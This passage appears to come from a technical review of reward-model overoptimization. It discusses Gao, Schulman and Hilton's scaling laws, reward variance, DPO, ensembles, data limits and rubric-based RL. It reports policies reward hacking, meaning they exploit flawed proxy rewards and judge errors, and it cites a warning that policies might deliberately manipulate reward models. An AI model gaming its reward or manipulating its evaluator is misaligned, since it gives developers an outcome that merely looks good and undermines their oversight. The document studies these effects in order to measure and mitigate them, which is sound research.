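To test this, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. The initial policy was a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs generated by the initial policy and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the gaps between the gold scores without changing their order. They measured on-policy accuracy on the initial policy's responses and off-policy accuracy on the UltraFeedback responses.

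| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| *Gold reward itself* | *0.256* | *100%* | *100%* |

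They put all the scores on a common scale and trained the policy with RLOO, an alternative to PPO that needs less compute. The next table shows how each property correlated with the rise in reward after one pass through the training prompts.

| Property | Proxy reward, Pearson | Proxy reward, Spearman | Gold reward, Pearson | Gold reward, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
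| On-policy accuracy | −0.76 | 0.14 | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.93 | −0.94 | −0.51 | −0.54 |
| Both accuracies together | −0.87 | −0.49 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Variance and accuracy, averaged | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Reward variance predicted the rise in proxy reward almost perfectly. The rise in gold reward also depended on accuracy, so a measure combining variance and accuracy predicted it best. Training with the compressed reward model was slow, although the model's ranking was perfect. In the first couple of passes, training on a proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, which had a variance of only 0.256.

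These correlations rest on six reward models, and the deliberately compressed one strongly influences them. Assuming no ties, the published rank correlations fit only one order of gold-reward gains, from largest to smallest: the models with 50%, 75%, 100% and 25% on-policy pairs, then the compressed model, then the model with no on-policy pairs. Among the five models trained in the ordinary way, variance and on-policy accuracy rank the models identically, and each has a rank correlation of 0.6 with the gain. Off-policy accuracy, which benchmarks measure, has a rank correlation of −0.3 with the gain. The experiment therefore confirms that variance matters, but a designer choosing among ordinary reward models might have learned just as much from on-policy accuracy.

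A second experiment used four public reward models and several initial policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward model that produced the largest gain in gold reward differed between policies, as the theory predicts. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but the gold reward didn't rise to match because the model's accuracy was low.

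High variance thus indicates fast movement, but the movement may be in the wrong direction. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer on a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner than when they trained on the gold reward itself, and it could fall. In the invented example with the odd response, the proxy's initial variance is 0.25, the same as the true reward's to four decimal places, and does not predict the later collapse.

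### Which quantities are available beforehand

Reward variance is the easiest to measure. A designer samples several responses to each training prompt from the initial policy and scores them, without needing labels or a gold reward. To compare candidate rewards fairly, the designer must put them on a common scale, and must measure the variance again for every new policy.

The same samples show the upper tail of the proxy reward, but they can miss rare flaws. A 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million response at least once requires about 3 million samples. If the response does appear, its score of 5 stands out among zeros and ones, and a person reading the highest-scoring outputs could recognize the problem without a formula for the true reward. Searching directly for high-scoring text needs fewer samples but may return strings that the policy wouldn't write after any realistic amount of training.

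Measuring on-policy accuracy requires human judgements. At an accuracy of about 66%, roughly 2,200 labelled pairs give a standard error of one percentage point, which is too large to distinguish the two best on-policy scores in the experiment above. The labels also apply only to the initial policy.

The regret bound, the tail of the error and the test for hackability all require the true reward on outputs that the initial policy may never produce. For all three, researchers can only run experiments that use a gold reward in place of the true reward.

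## The scaling laws of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Researchers had often seen overoptimization before 2022 but had rarely measured it carefully, because that requires a great many human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model. Their experiment produced two short formulas for how the gold reward rises and falls under optimization, and several later attempts to predict overoptimization build on these formulas.

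### A reward model in place of people

Neighbouring points on an overoptimization curve differ only slightly in quality, so each point needs many labels. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from an even split takes about 2,500 comparisons. Measuring ten points for each of ten reward models would take 250,000 comparisons, nearly four times as many as OpenAI's summarization team collected.

Gao and colleagues took their gold reward from a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They left out two even smaller proxies that did little better than chance.

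The team then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold reward model. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. A gold reward of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

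Best-of-n is cheap to measure because a single batch of responses covers every value of $n$. OpenAI had described the method earlier in 2022. Draw $N$ responses, rank them by proxy reward from worst to best, and consider every possible subset of size $n$. The response at rank $i$ has the highest proxy reward in a subset whenever the other $n-1$ members come from the $i-1$ responses below it. Its weight is the share of all subsets in which this happens:

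$$w_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

Multiplying each response's gold reward by its weight and adding up the results gives the average gold reward of best-of-n.

With four responses and $n = 2$, there are six pairs. The top response wins three of them, the next wins two, the third wins one and the worst wins none, so their weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0.

Gao and colleagues list the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

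| $n$ | Selected answer, in brief | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | A thing for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

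The proxy reward can only go up as $n$ grows, but the gold reward can rise or fall. The correct answer is selected at $n = 10$, but a response about a tornado replaces it at larger $n$. The gold reward is this erratic on single prompts and follows a smooth curve only when averaged over many prompts.

### Two formulas

Gao and colleagues express the gold reward in terms of

$$d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

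where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the starting policy. For small changes to a policy, doubling the size of the change roughly quadruples the KL divergence, so the square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. It also suits best-of-n. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of $n$ draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the average, and $\log n$ is close to the KL divergence. In a simple model with normally distributed rewards, Aouad and colleagues later proved that no policy within $K$ nats of the starting one can gain more than $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations.

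For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward follows the curve that Kim and colleagues later used to define $\gamma$:

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

$$R = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between optimizers and can vary with the reward model. (Gao and colleagues call them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but $\beta$ is also the usual symbol for the coefficient of a KL penalty.) Dividing the formulas by $d$ makes them easier to compare and gives the average gain per unit of distance. In best-of-n, this average falls by $b$ for every extra unit of distance. In reinforcement learning, it falls by $b \log 2$, or about $0.69b$, every time the distance doubles.

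The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right near $d = 0$, because its slope becomes infinite there. Gao and colleagues tried replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, which fixes the slope, but this version extrapolated much worse. They also tried $d(a - b\,d^{\,c})$, which has an extra coefficient $c$. The best fits had a small $c$, which makes the curve nearly the same as the logarithmic one.

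Gao, Schulman and Hilton connect the coefficients to Manheim and Garrabrant's types of Goodhart's law. Proxy scores rise roughly in proportion to $d$, so they measure regressional Goodhart, the ordinary loss from selecting on noise, by the difference between the slope of the proxy score and $a$. They attribute $b$ mostly to extremal Goodhart. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader doubted that these effects separate neatly. Gao and colleagues replied that part of regressional Goodhart does separate neatly, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

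The reader's doubt seems justified, especially for reinforcement learning. Because $\log d$ is zero at $d = 1$, $a$ is the gain at a KL divergence of 1 nat. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats would change the ratio of $a$ to $b$ without changing the curve, so it is hard to defend giving each coefficient a physical meaning.

### Where the gold reward peaks

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n,

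$$\frac{dR}{dd} = a - 2b\,d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

For reinforcement learning,

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\,a/b - 1}, \qquad R^* = b\,e^{\,a/b-1}$$

(One caption in the paper labels $a/(2b)$ as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

A designer who knew $a$ and $b$ could calculate in advance how hard to optimize, but small errors in the coefficients can move the peak a long way. The table below sets $a = 1$ for both optimizers and compares two nearby values of $b$. These values are illustrative, not fitted to the experiment.

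| | $b = 0.25$ | $b = 0.30$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Best-of-n** | | |
| Distance $d$ at the peak | 2.0 | 1.67 |
| KL divergence | 4.0 nats | 2.8 nats |
| Best $n$ | about 147 | about 43 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| **Reinforcement learning** | | |
| Distance $d$ at the peak | 20.1 | 10.3 |
| KL divergence | 403 nats | 106 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 5.02 | 3.09 |

Raising $b$ by a fifth cuts the best $n$ by more than two thirds and nearly halves the distance at which reinforcement learning should stop. In best-of-n, the best distance changes only modestly, but $n$ grows exponentially with the square of the distance. In reinforcement learning, the best distance depends exponentially on $a/b$.

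A wrong forecast can do much more damage in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling. Suppose a designer believes that $b$ is 0.25 when it is really 0.30. In best-of-n sampling, the designer uses best-of-147 instead of best-of-43 and gets a gold reward of 0.80 instead of 0.83. The loss is 4% because the curve is flat near its top. In reinforcement learning, the same mistake leads the designer to train to a distance of 20.1, where the gold reward is 2.01, 35% below the maximum of 3.09.

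If the designer makes the opposite mistake and stops reinforcement learning at 10.3 when the peak is at 20.1, the loss is 14%. When $b$ is uncertain, stopping too early is therefore safer than stopping too late.

Real peaks may come much sooner than in this example. OpenAI's summarization policies began to get worse at around 10 nats, or a distance of 3.2. If the reinforcement-learning formula holds there, $a/b$ was about 2.15, and a 20% larger $b$ would have moved the peak to about 5 nats.

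### One advance prediction and many fits

The advance prediction is the best-of-n test described earlier, in which a formula chosen on data up to $n = 1{,}000$ still worked at $n = 60{,}000$. The extrapolation is shorter than it looks, because taking sixty times as many samples increases the distance by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16.

The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker. Gao and colleagues state in the 2023 published version that they chose it after seeing the whole data set. They then fitted $a$ and $b$ to the early part of each curve and compared the result with the later part. They would probably have already rejected a formula that did badly on the later data, as they did with $\log(1+d)$.

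Both tests use the early part of a reward model's curve to predict the rest. A designer with a new reward model would rather know the curve before optimizing at all, which requires predicting its coefficients.

With the policy and the amount of data held constant, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the reward model's number of parameters, roughly in proportion to its logarithm. In reinforcement learning, the same $a$ worked for every reward model, while $b$ got smaller as the reward model grew, so larger reward models withstood more optimization.

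As an example of forecasting from such a trend, suppose $a$ is 1 and best-of-n experiments give a $b$ of 0.35 for a reward model with 10 million parameters and 0.30 for one with 100 million. A logarithmic trend predicts a $b$ of 0.25 for a model with a billion parameters, which makes the best $n$ 147. If the predicted $b$ is off by 0.01 in either direction, the best $n$ could be anywhere from about 109 to 208. This hardly matters for best-of-n, since the curve is flat near its peak. For reinforcement learning, an error of 0.01 in $b$ would shift the peak distance by around 16%.

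Gao and colleagues used the fitted coefficients to calculate peak scores for each size of reward model, and they present this as a way to predict the properties of training runs. The trend is promising, but they fitted it to results they already had. They don't describe a test in which they fitted the trend to small reward models and predicted the curve of a larger one before measuring it.

### More data, fewer regularities

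The team also varied the number of comparisons. More data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but the coefficients followed no clear trend. Aouad and colleagues point out that this left the field without an explicit law for the amount of preference data.

The clearest pattern was that reward models of every size did hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. To find out whether these models just needed more training, the team trained some of them on the same 2,000 comparisons four times over. The results below are averages across reward model sizes. The loss measures how badly a reward model predicts held-out comparisons, and random guessing gives 0.693.

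| Training data | Loss on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, used once | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, used four times | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, used once | 0.655 |

Repeating the data did not change the gold reward after optimization either, but new data raised it substantially. Larger reward models did not need noticeably less data than smaller ones to get past the threshold. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so the team warned that it might be peculiar to their setup.

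Gao, Schulman and Hilton hypothesized that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. If so, a designer could estimate a reward model's robustness from an ordinary test set before optimizing against it. The three compared this loss with the gold reward at best-of-1,000 and found what they call "weak evidence" for the hypothesis. That evidence comes only from reward models that share an architecture and one source of noise-free labels. Wen and colleagues later found that reward models with similar accuracy can produce quite different policies, which suggests that the relation between test loss and robustness is weaker in general.

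### The score a designer can see

During a real training run, the proxy reward is the only score a designer gets without extra evaluation. Gao and colleagues found it harder to model than the gold reward. The best-of-n proxy scores are nearly linear in $d$, but they curve slightly, and a straight line fit them poorly. They also tried the formulas they had used for the gold reward, but for both optimizers these underestimated the proxy scores at large distances.

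These formulas therefore don't let anyone infer the hidden gold curve from a proxy curve. The proxy score normally keeps rising both before and after the gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues left a better understanding of proxy scores to future work.

### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy overoptimized at about the same point as a smaller one, though a more capable policy might be expected to find a reward model's flaws sooner. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using proxy reward models with 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same.

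This surprised the team, who suggest that a larger policy may only be better at imitating the human demonstrations it first learned from, which would raise its starting quality without making it a stronger optimizer. If the result held generally, a designer could measure the safe KL divergence on a small policy and reuse it for a large one. Two sizes are too few to establish that, and both policies were weak by current standards. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) have since tested a wider range of policy sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with a different kind of reward model and a different optimizer.

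### What a KL penalty buys

Developers usually add a KL penalty to try to limit overoptimization. In this experiment, the penalty had no measurable benefit beyond keeping the policy closer to its starting point. Policies trained with different penalties had about the same gold reward at the same KL divergence, so developers could have achieved about the same results by training without a penalty and stopping at the right time.

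The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but left the gold reward unchanged, which widened the gap between the two and made the proxy more misleading. When a reader asked why, Gao and colleagues guessed that runs with a high penalty need many more steps to reach the same KL divergence, and that something odd happens during those extra steps.

They are less confident in this finding than in their others. It rests on curves that appear to overlap in a plot, and they had seen signs that it depends on the training settings. Their runs without an explicit penalty were also still somewhat constrained, because PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

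Lambert, by contrast, writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, though training may take more steps. He cites no experiment for this, so the overlapping curves from Gao and colleagues are better evidence, at least for settings like theirs.

### Comparing the optimizers

Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n partly because each step of PPO changes the policy left by the step before, whereas best-of-n searches close to the starting policy. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the distance $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. In the illustrative example, moving the peak from $d = 20.1$ to $d = 10.3$ would mean stopping after about half as many steps.

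When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two rewards but later reached a higher peak gold reward.

Proxy reward may therefore be a better common scale for optimization pressure than KL divergence. If so, one might forecast with little compute when to stop a reinforcement-learning run, by using best-of-n to find the proxy score at which the gold reward peaks. Gao, Schulman and Hilton didn't test this rule. It would probably be only approximate, since the best-of-n and reinforcement-learning curves differ early on and at the peak, and it would still require gold scores for the best-of-n responses.

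### Replacing the reward model along the way

Developers can also collect new comparisons from the current policy and train a new reward model before continuing. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this helps. They assumed that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that distances add up. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

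The extra term $b\,d\log k$ is the benefit of fresh reward models. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.30$ and a total distance of 20.1, a single reward model gives a gain of 2.0 and four successive ones give about 10.4. The team associates part of the loss with $a$, and that part remains because each new reward model has its own noise.

A designer should be suspicious of the size of this predicted gain. According to the formula, the reward grows without limit as the rounds become shorter and more numerous, because the slope is infinite at $d = 0$, a region where Gao and colleagues don't trust the formula. They say the result must fail beyond some number of rounds and list multi-round training as something still to test.

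### What the gold reward leaves out

Every coefficient in the experiment came from gold scores. To use the formulas on a real objective, a designer would need people to judge outputs at several levels of optimization, then fit $a$ and $b$ and extrapolate. This is feasible for mild best-of-n selection, which needs no training, but the labels are expensive. Noise in the labels would also make $b$ uncertain, and the peak is very sensitive to $b$.

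Gao and colleagues distinguish three gaps between a reward model and what people want. The reward model may be unreliable on unfamiliar text, it may fit its training data imperfectly, and the data may not reflect what people intended. Their setup covers only the first two, because it treats the gold reward as the truth by definition. In the riddle, the gold reward model scored the pothole at 0.55 and the sponge at 0.48, so a move from sponge to pothole counts as an improvement in the experiment, even though the sponge is the right answer. Gao and colleagues consider it plausible that most of the difficulty of giving AI systems the right objective lies in the third gap.

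The gold and proxy models also share the GPT-3 architecture, and a mistake they both make doesn't lower the gold reward. The published version therefore describes the measured overoptimization as a lower bound, and says the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. This matters for the trend in $b$, because some of the apparent robustness of the largest proxies may come from their similarity to the gold model.

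The main results all come from one set of instruction-following prompts and mostly default PPO settings. The team saw similar-looking curves on WebGPT's long-form questions but did not report fits for them. The reinforcement-learning formula has been useful elsewhere, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits it to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4-judged win rates in place of a gold reward.

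Smooth formulas also extrapolate well only if nothing abrupt happens beyond the fitted range. That condition fails in the earlier invented example, where the proxy greatly overrates a one-in-a-million response. Fitting the reinforcement-learning formula to the example's first two gains in true reward puts the peak at roughly 20 nats, but the true reward has already started falling by the time optimization reaches 0.78 nats.

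Gao and colleagues warned that policies might deliberately manipulate the reward model, and thought this might also cause abrupt shifts in behaviour. Coefficients fitted to policies that don't manipulate a reward model can't be used to predict when a stronger policy will start doing so.

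## Later experiments that test or extend the scaling laws

Later experiments have found that quality rises and then falls, as the formulas of Gao and colleagues describe, with proxies quite unlike OpenAI's reward models, including rubrics and image scorers. Where researchers fitted coefficients at all, they fitted new ones. If the coefficients carry over to a new setting, a designer can calculate the curve's peak beforehand. If only the shape carries over, the designer can expect a rise and fall but has to measure the new curve to find its peak.

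### Training directly on comparisons

DPO policies can get worse with more training, even though DPO has no separate reward model to overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* studies this using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts. The training methods were DPO and two close relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different losses to the same comparisons. Seven settings of the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ let the policies move different distances from their starting point. GPT-4 then compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset, and the policy's win rate replaced the gold reward.

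The win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Policies with a loose KL constraint often did best after only a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement-learning formula, $d(a - b\log d)$, fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well. The experiments therefore reproduced the rise and fall but did not show which of these two formulas describes it better.

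The smallest DPO model overoptimized almost immediately and the largest did so much less, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that policy size had little effect on where the gold reward peaked. The two results may be compatible. A DPO policy is also its own reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model, and larger reward models did withstand more optimization in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

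Among models of the same size, a policy's win rate had no discernible relation to how often its implicit reward ranked preference pairs correctly. One reason is that a finite set of comparisons leaves most of the policy undetermined. Suppose labellers compare responses A and B twice, prefer each once, and never compare C with anything. If A and B start out equally likely, any policy that keeps them equally likely minimizes DPO's loss. A policy that writes A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that writes A and B 1% of the time each and C 98% of the time.

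### Noisy labels and ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the OpenAI experiment with open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold reward, and the proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The team flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers.

Larger proxies and more data again gave higher gold rewards, but the team reported no coefficients. With clean labels, they found it hard to observe overoptimization in best-of-n, even at $n = 12{,}500$, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. For PPO, they estimated KL by averaging half the square of the log probability ratio. This approximates the KL divergence only when the two policies are close, so a peak on their PPO plots can't be compared with one on OpenAI's.

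The most useful result for forecasting comes from an appendix that compares five reward models trained on identical data and differing only in random seed. Their losses on held-out comparisons differed slightly. The model with the highest loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had hypothesized that reward models with equal held-out loss would be equally robust, but here held-out loss did not predict robustness even among models this similar.

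The team mainly wanted to prevent overoptimization by combining the five reward models. Suppose the models score one response 3.0, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9, and all five give a second response 1.2. The first response has the higher mean, 1.4 to 1.2, because of a single high score, but the second has the higher minimum, 1.2 to 0.9. A third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. With a multiplier of 0.5, the first response scores 1.08 and the second still scores 1.2.

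With noisy labels, best-of-n selection by the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimization, but selection by its minimum or variance-penalized score did not. In PPO, the minimum and variance-penalized scores needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent a decline, while a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 and lost considerable quality. Scaling-law coefficients fitted to one of the five reward models would therefore have mispredicted the ensemble's results, even though all five models were trained on the same comparisons.

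### How much a set of comparisons can support

Aouad and colleagues derive their law for the amount of preference data from a simple model. Every possible response has an independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. The policy may use $M$ comparisons and move at most $K$ nats from its starting point. Its average gain $\Delta$ in gold reward then satisfies

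$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Ignoring constants, the gain grows with the square root of $K$ or $\log M$, whichever is smaller. More data therefore raises the limit only when $\log M$ is smaller, and more optimization raises it only when the KL budget $K$ is smaller.

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL limit, a starting policy that knows nothing about rewards picks responses whose rewards are ordinary draws from the normal distribution. A standard inequality restricts how far a policy $K$ nats away can raise the average. For every positive $t$,

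$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. At best, the policy can find the top response among the $2pM$ relevant ones, and the largest of $N$ normal draws averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

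Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to the limit. They compare every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which gives a complete ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, this ranks about 775 responses. Since the logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm, the gain from choosing the best response falls short of the upper bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ for large budgets. Labels with Bradley-Terry noise give the same growth rate, though it may take many more comparisons to appear.

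The theorem suggests choosing how far to optimize so that $K$ grows in step with $\log(pM)$. With $p = 1$, that quantity is 6.4 nats for 600 comparisons and 12.6 nats for 300,000. But nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, and a value of 1% would lower both figures by 4.6 nats.

More seriously, the model contains no overoptimization. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, so its average equals the average gold reward for every policy, and a larger KL budget never lowers the gold reward. The theorem can explain why gains stop growing, but the later fall in gold reward must come from the errors of actual reward models, which the theory doesn't describe.

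### Five hundred times the data

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama as the gold reward. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Because the gold and proxy models came from different families, they were less likely to share mistakes than the models in the original setup. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the responses.

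The team trained ten reward models of each size on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They applied best-of-n selection to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any $n$. They also tested "tilting", which weights the same responses by the exponential of their proxy rewards. This imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, without training a policy.

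The table gives the r² for straight-line fits of the peak gold reward against four functions of $M$, in a selection of the settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
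| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, which means that returns diminish very quickly. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises from 2.53 to 3.55, or about 40%. (The fitted lines also have an intercept, so the gold reward itself need not rise by 40%.)

The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over plain $\log M$ is much weaker. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fits slightly better for the smallest proxy, though the team found no significant difference between the two for that proxy in any setting. For the larger proxies with exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits significantly better. The two curves are hard to tell apart because, if they agree at both ends of this range, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. A tenfold increase to three million comparisons would separate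 them somewhat better, since it would add 30% of the earlier rise under $\sqrt{\log M}$ and 37% under $\log M$.

$M$ also grows with the number of prompts, because each prompt supplied 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of labels. Collecting 300 more comparisons on prompts already in the dataset might help less than the fitted line implies.

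Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak but not its position, which is the main limitation for a designer deciding when to stop. In the best-of-n formula, the peak height is $a d^*/2$, where $d^*$ is the distance at the peak, so the height gives the position only if $a$ is known. If $a$ didn't depend on the amount of data, $d^*$ would also grow with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which would agree with the theorem's advice. The experiment doesn't test this, and Gao and colleagues saw no clear trend in either coefficient as they added data. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold reward to find each peak, and they leave human preferences and actual policy training for future work.

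### Rubrics as the proxy

Many developers now train policies with rubrics. A judge model checks each response against a list of criteria written for the prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the judge marks only the first and last as met, the reward is 0.7.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 policies on medical and science rubrics with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, they graded responses to separate benchmark questions with both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much and served as the gold reward.

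On the medical questions, the gold score of the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science, the gold score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Smaller policies followed the same pattern:

| Policy | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
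| 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

Yang and colleagues argue that a judge with a constant bias would shift the whole gold curve but could not bend it downwards. They are right, but a judge whose errors change with the policy's style could still distort it. Every response late in the science run reached the length limit, so part of the steep fall may come from answers that were cut off.

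Their remedy removes a random 30 to 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step, so a stock phrase that satisfies one criterion gets no reward when that criterion is missing. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, this hardly changed the peaks but slowed the decline. On science, removing half the criteria reduced the drop by step 600 from 21.5 points to 16.4.

The team also tried the opposite approach, giving more weight to criteria on which the sampled responses differed most. This run finished at 27.0% on the medical questions, below the ordinary run's 28.2%. The result is consistent with Razin and colleagues' earlier finding that high reward variance speeds up learning, possibly in the wrong direction, although it comes from a single run.

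### Judge errors and missing criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) distinguishes reward hacking caused by a judge that credits criteria the response doesn't meet from reward hacking caused by a rubric that leaves out something important. A gold judge that uses the same rubric as the proxy can reveal only the first kind.

One experiment measured judge errors by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked the results. At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated the weighted share of criteria newly credited to the policy that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%,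 with no upward trend.

On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. These numbers allow a rough check of the reinforcement-learning formula, which predicts that at $x$ times the distance where the gain peaks, the gain is $x(1 - \log x)$ times its peak value, whatever the coefficients. If distance grew in proportion to training steps, as it roughly did in OpenAI's PPO runs without a KL penalty, step 450 would correspond to $x = 2.25$, and the policy should have lost 57% of its gain instead of 25%. An $x$ of 1.8 would match the result. Neither rubric study plots its curves against KL divergence, so their runs confirm that performance rises and then falls but don't test the formula.

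The two medical peaks, at step 200 and near step 240, are close enough to suggest that timing might carry over between similar runs. However, both studies come from Scale AI and use GPT-4o-mini with rubrics from the same collection, and nobody used one run to predict the other.

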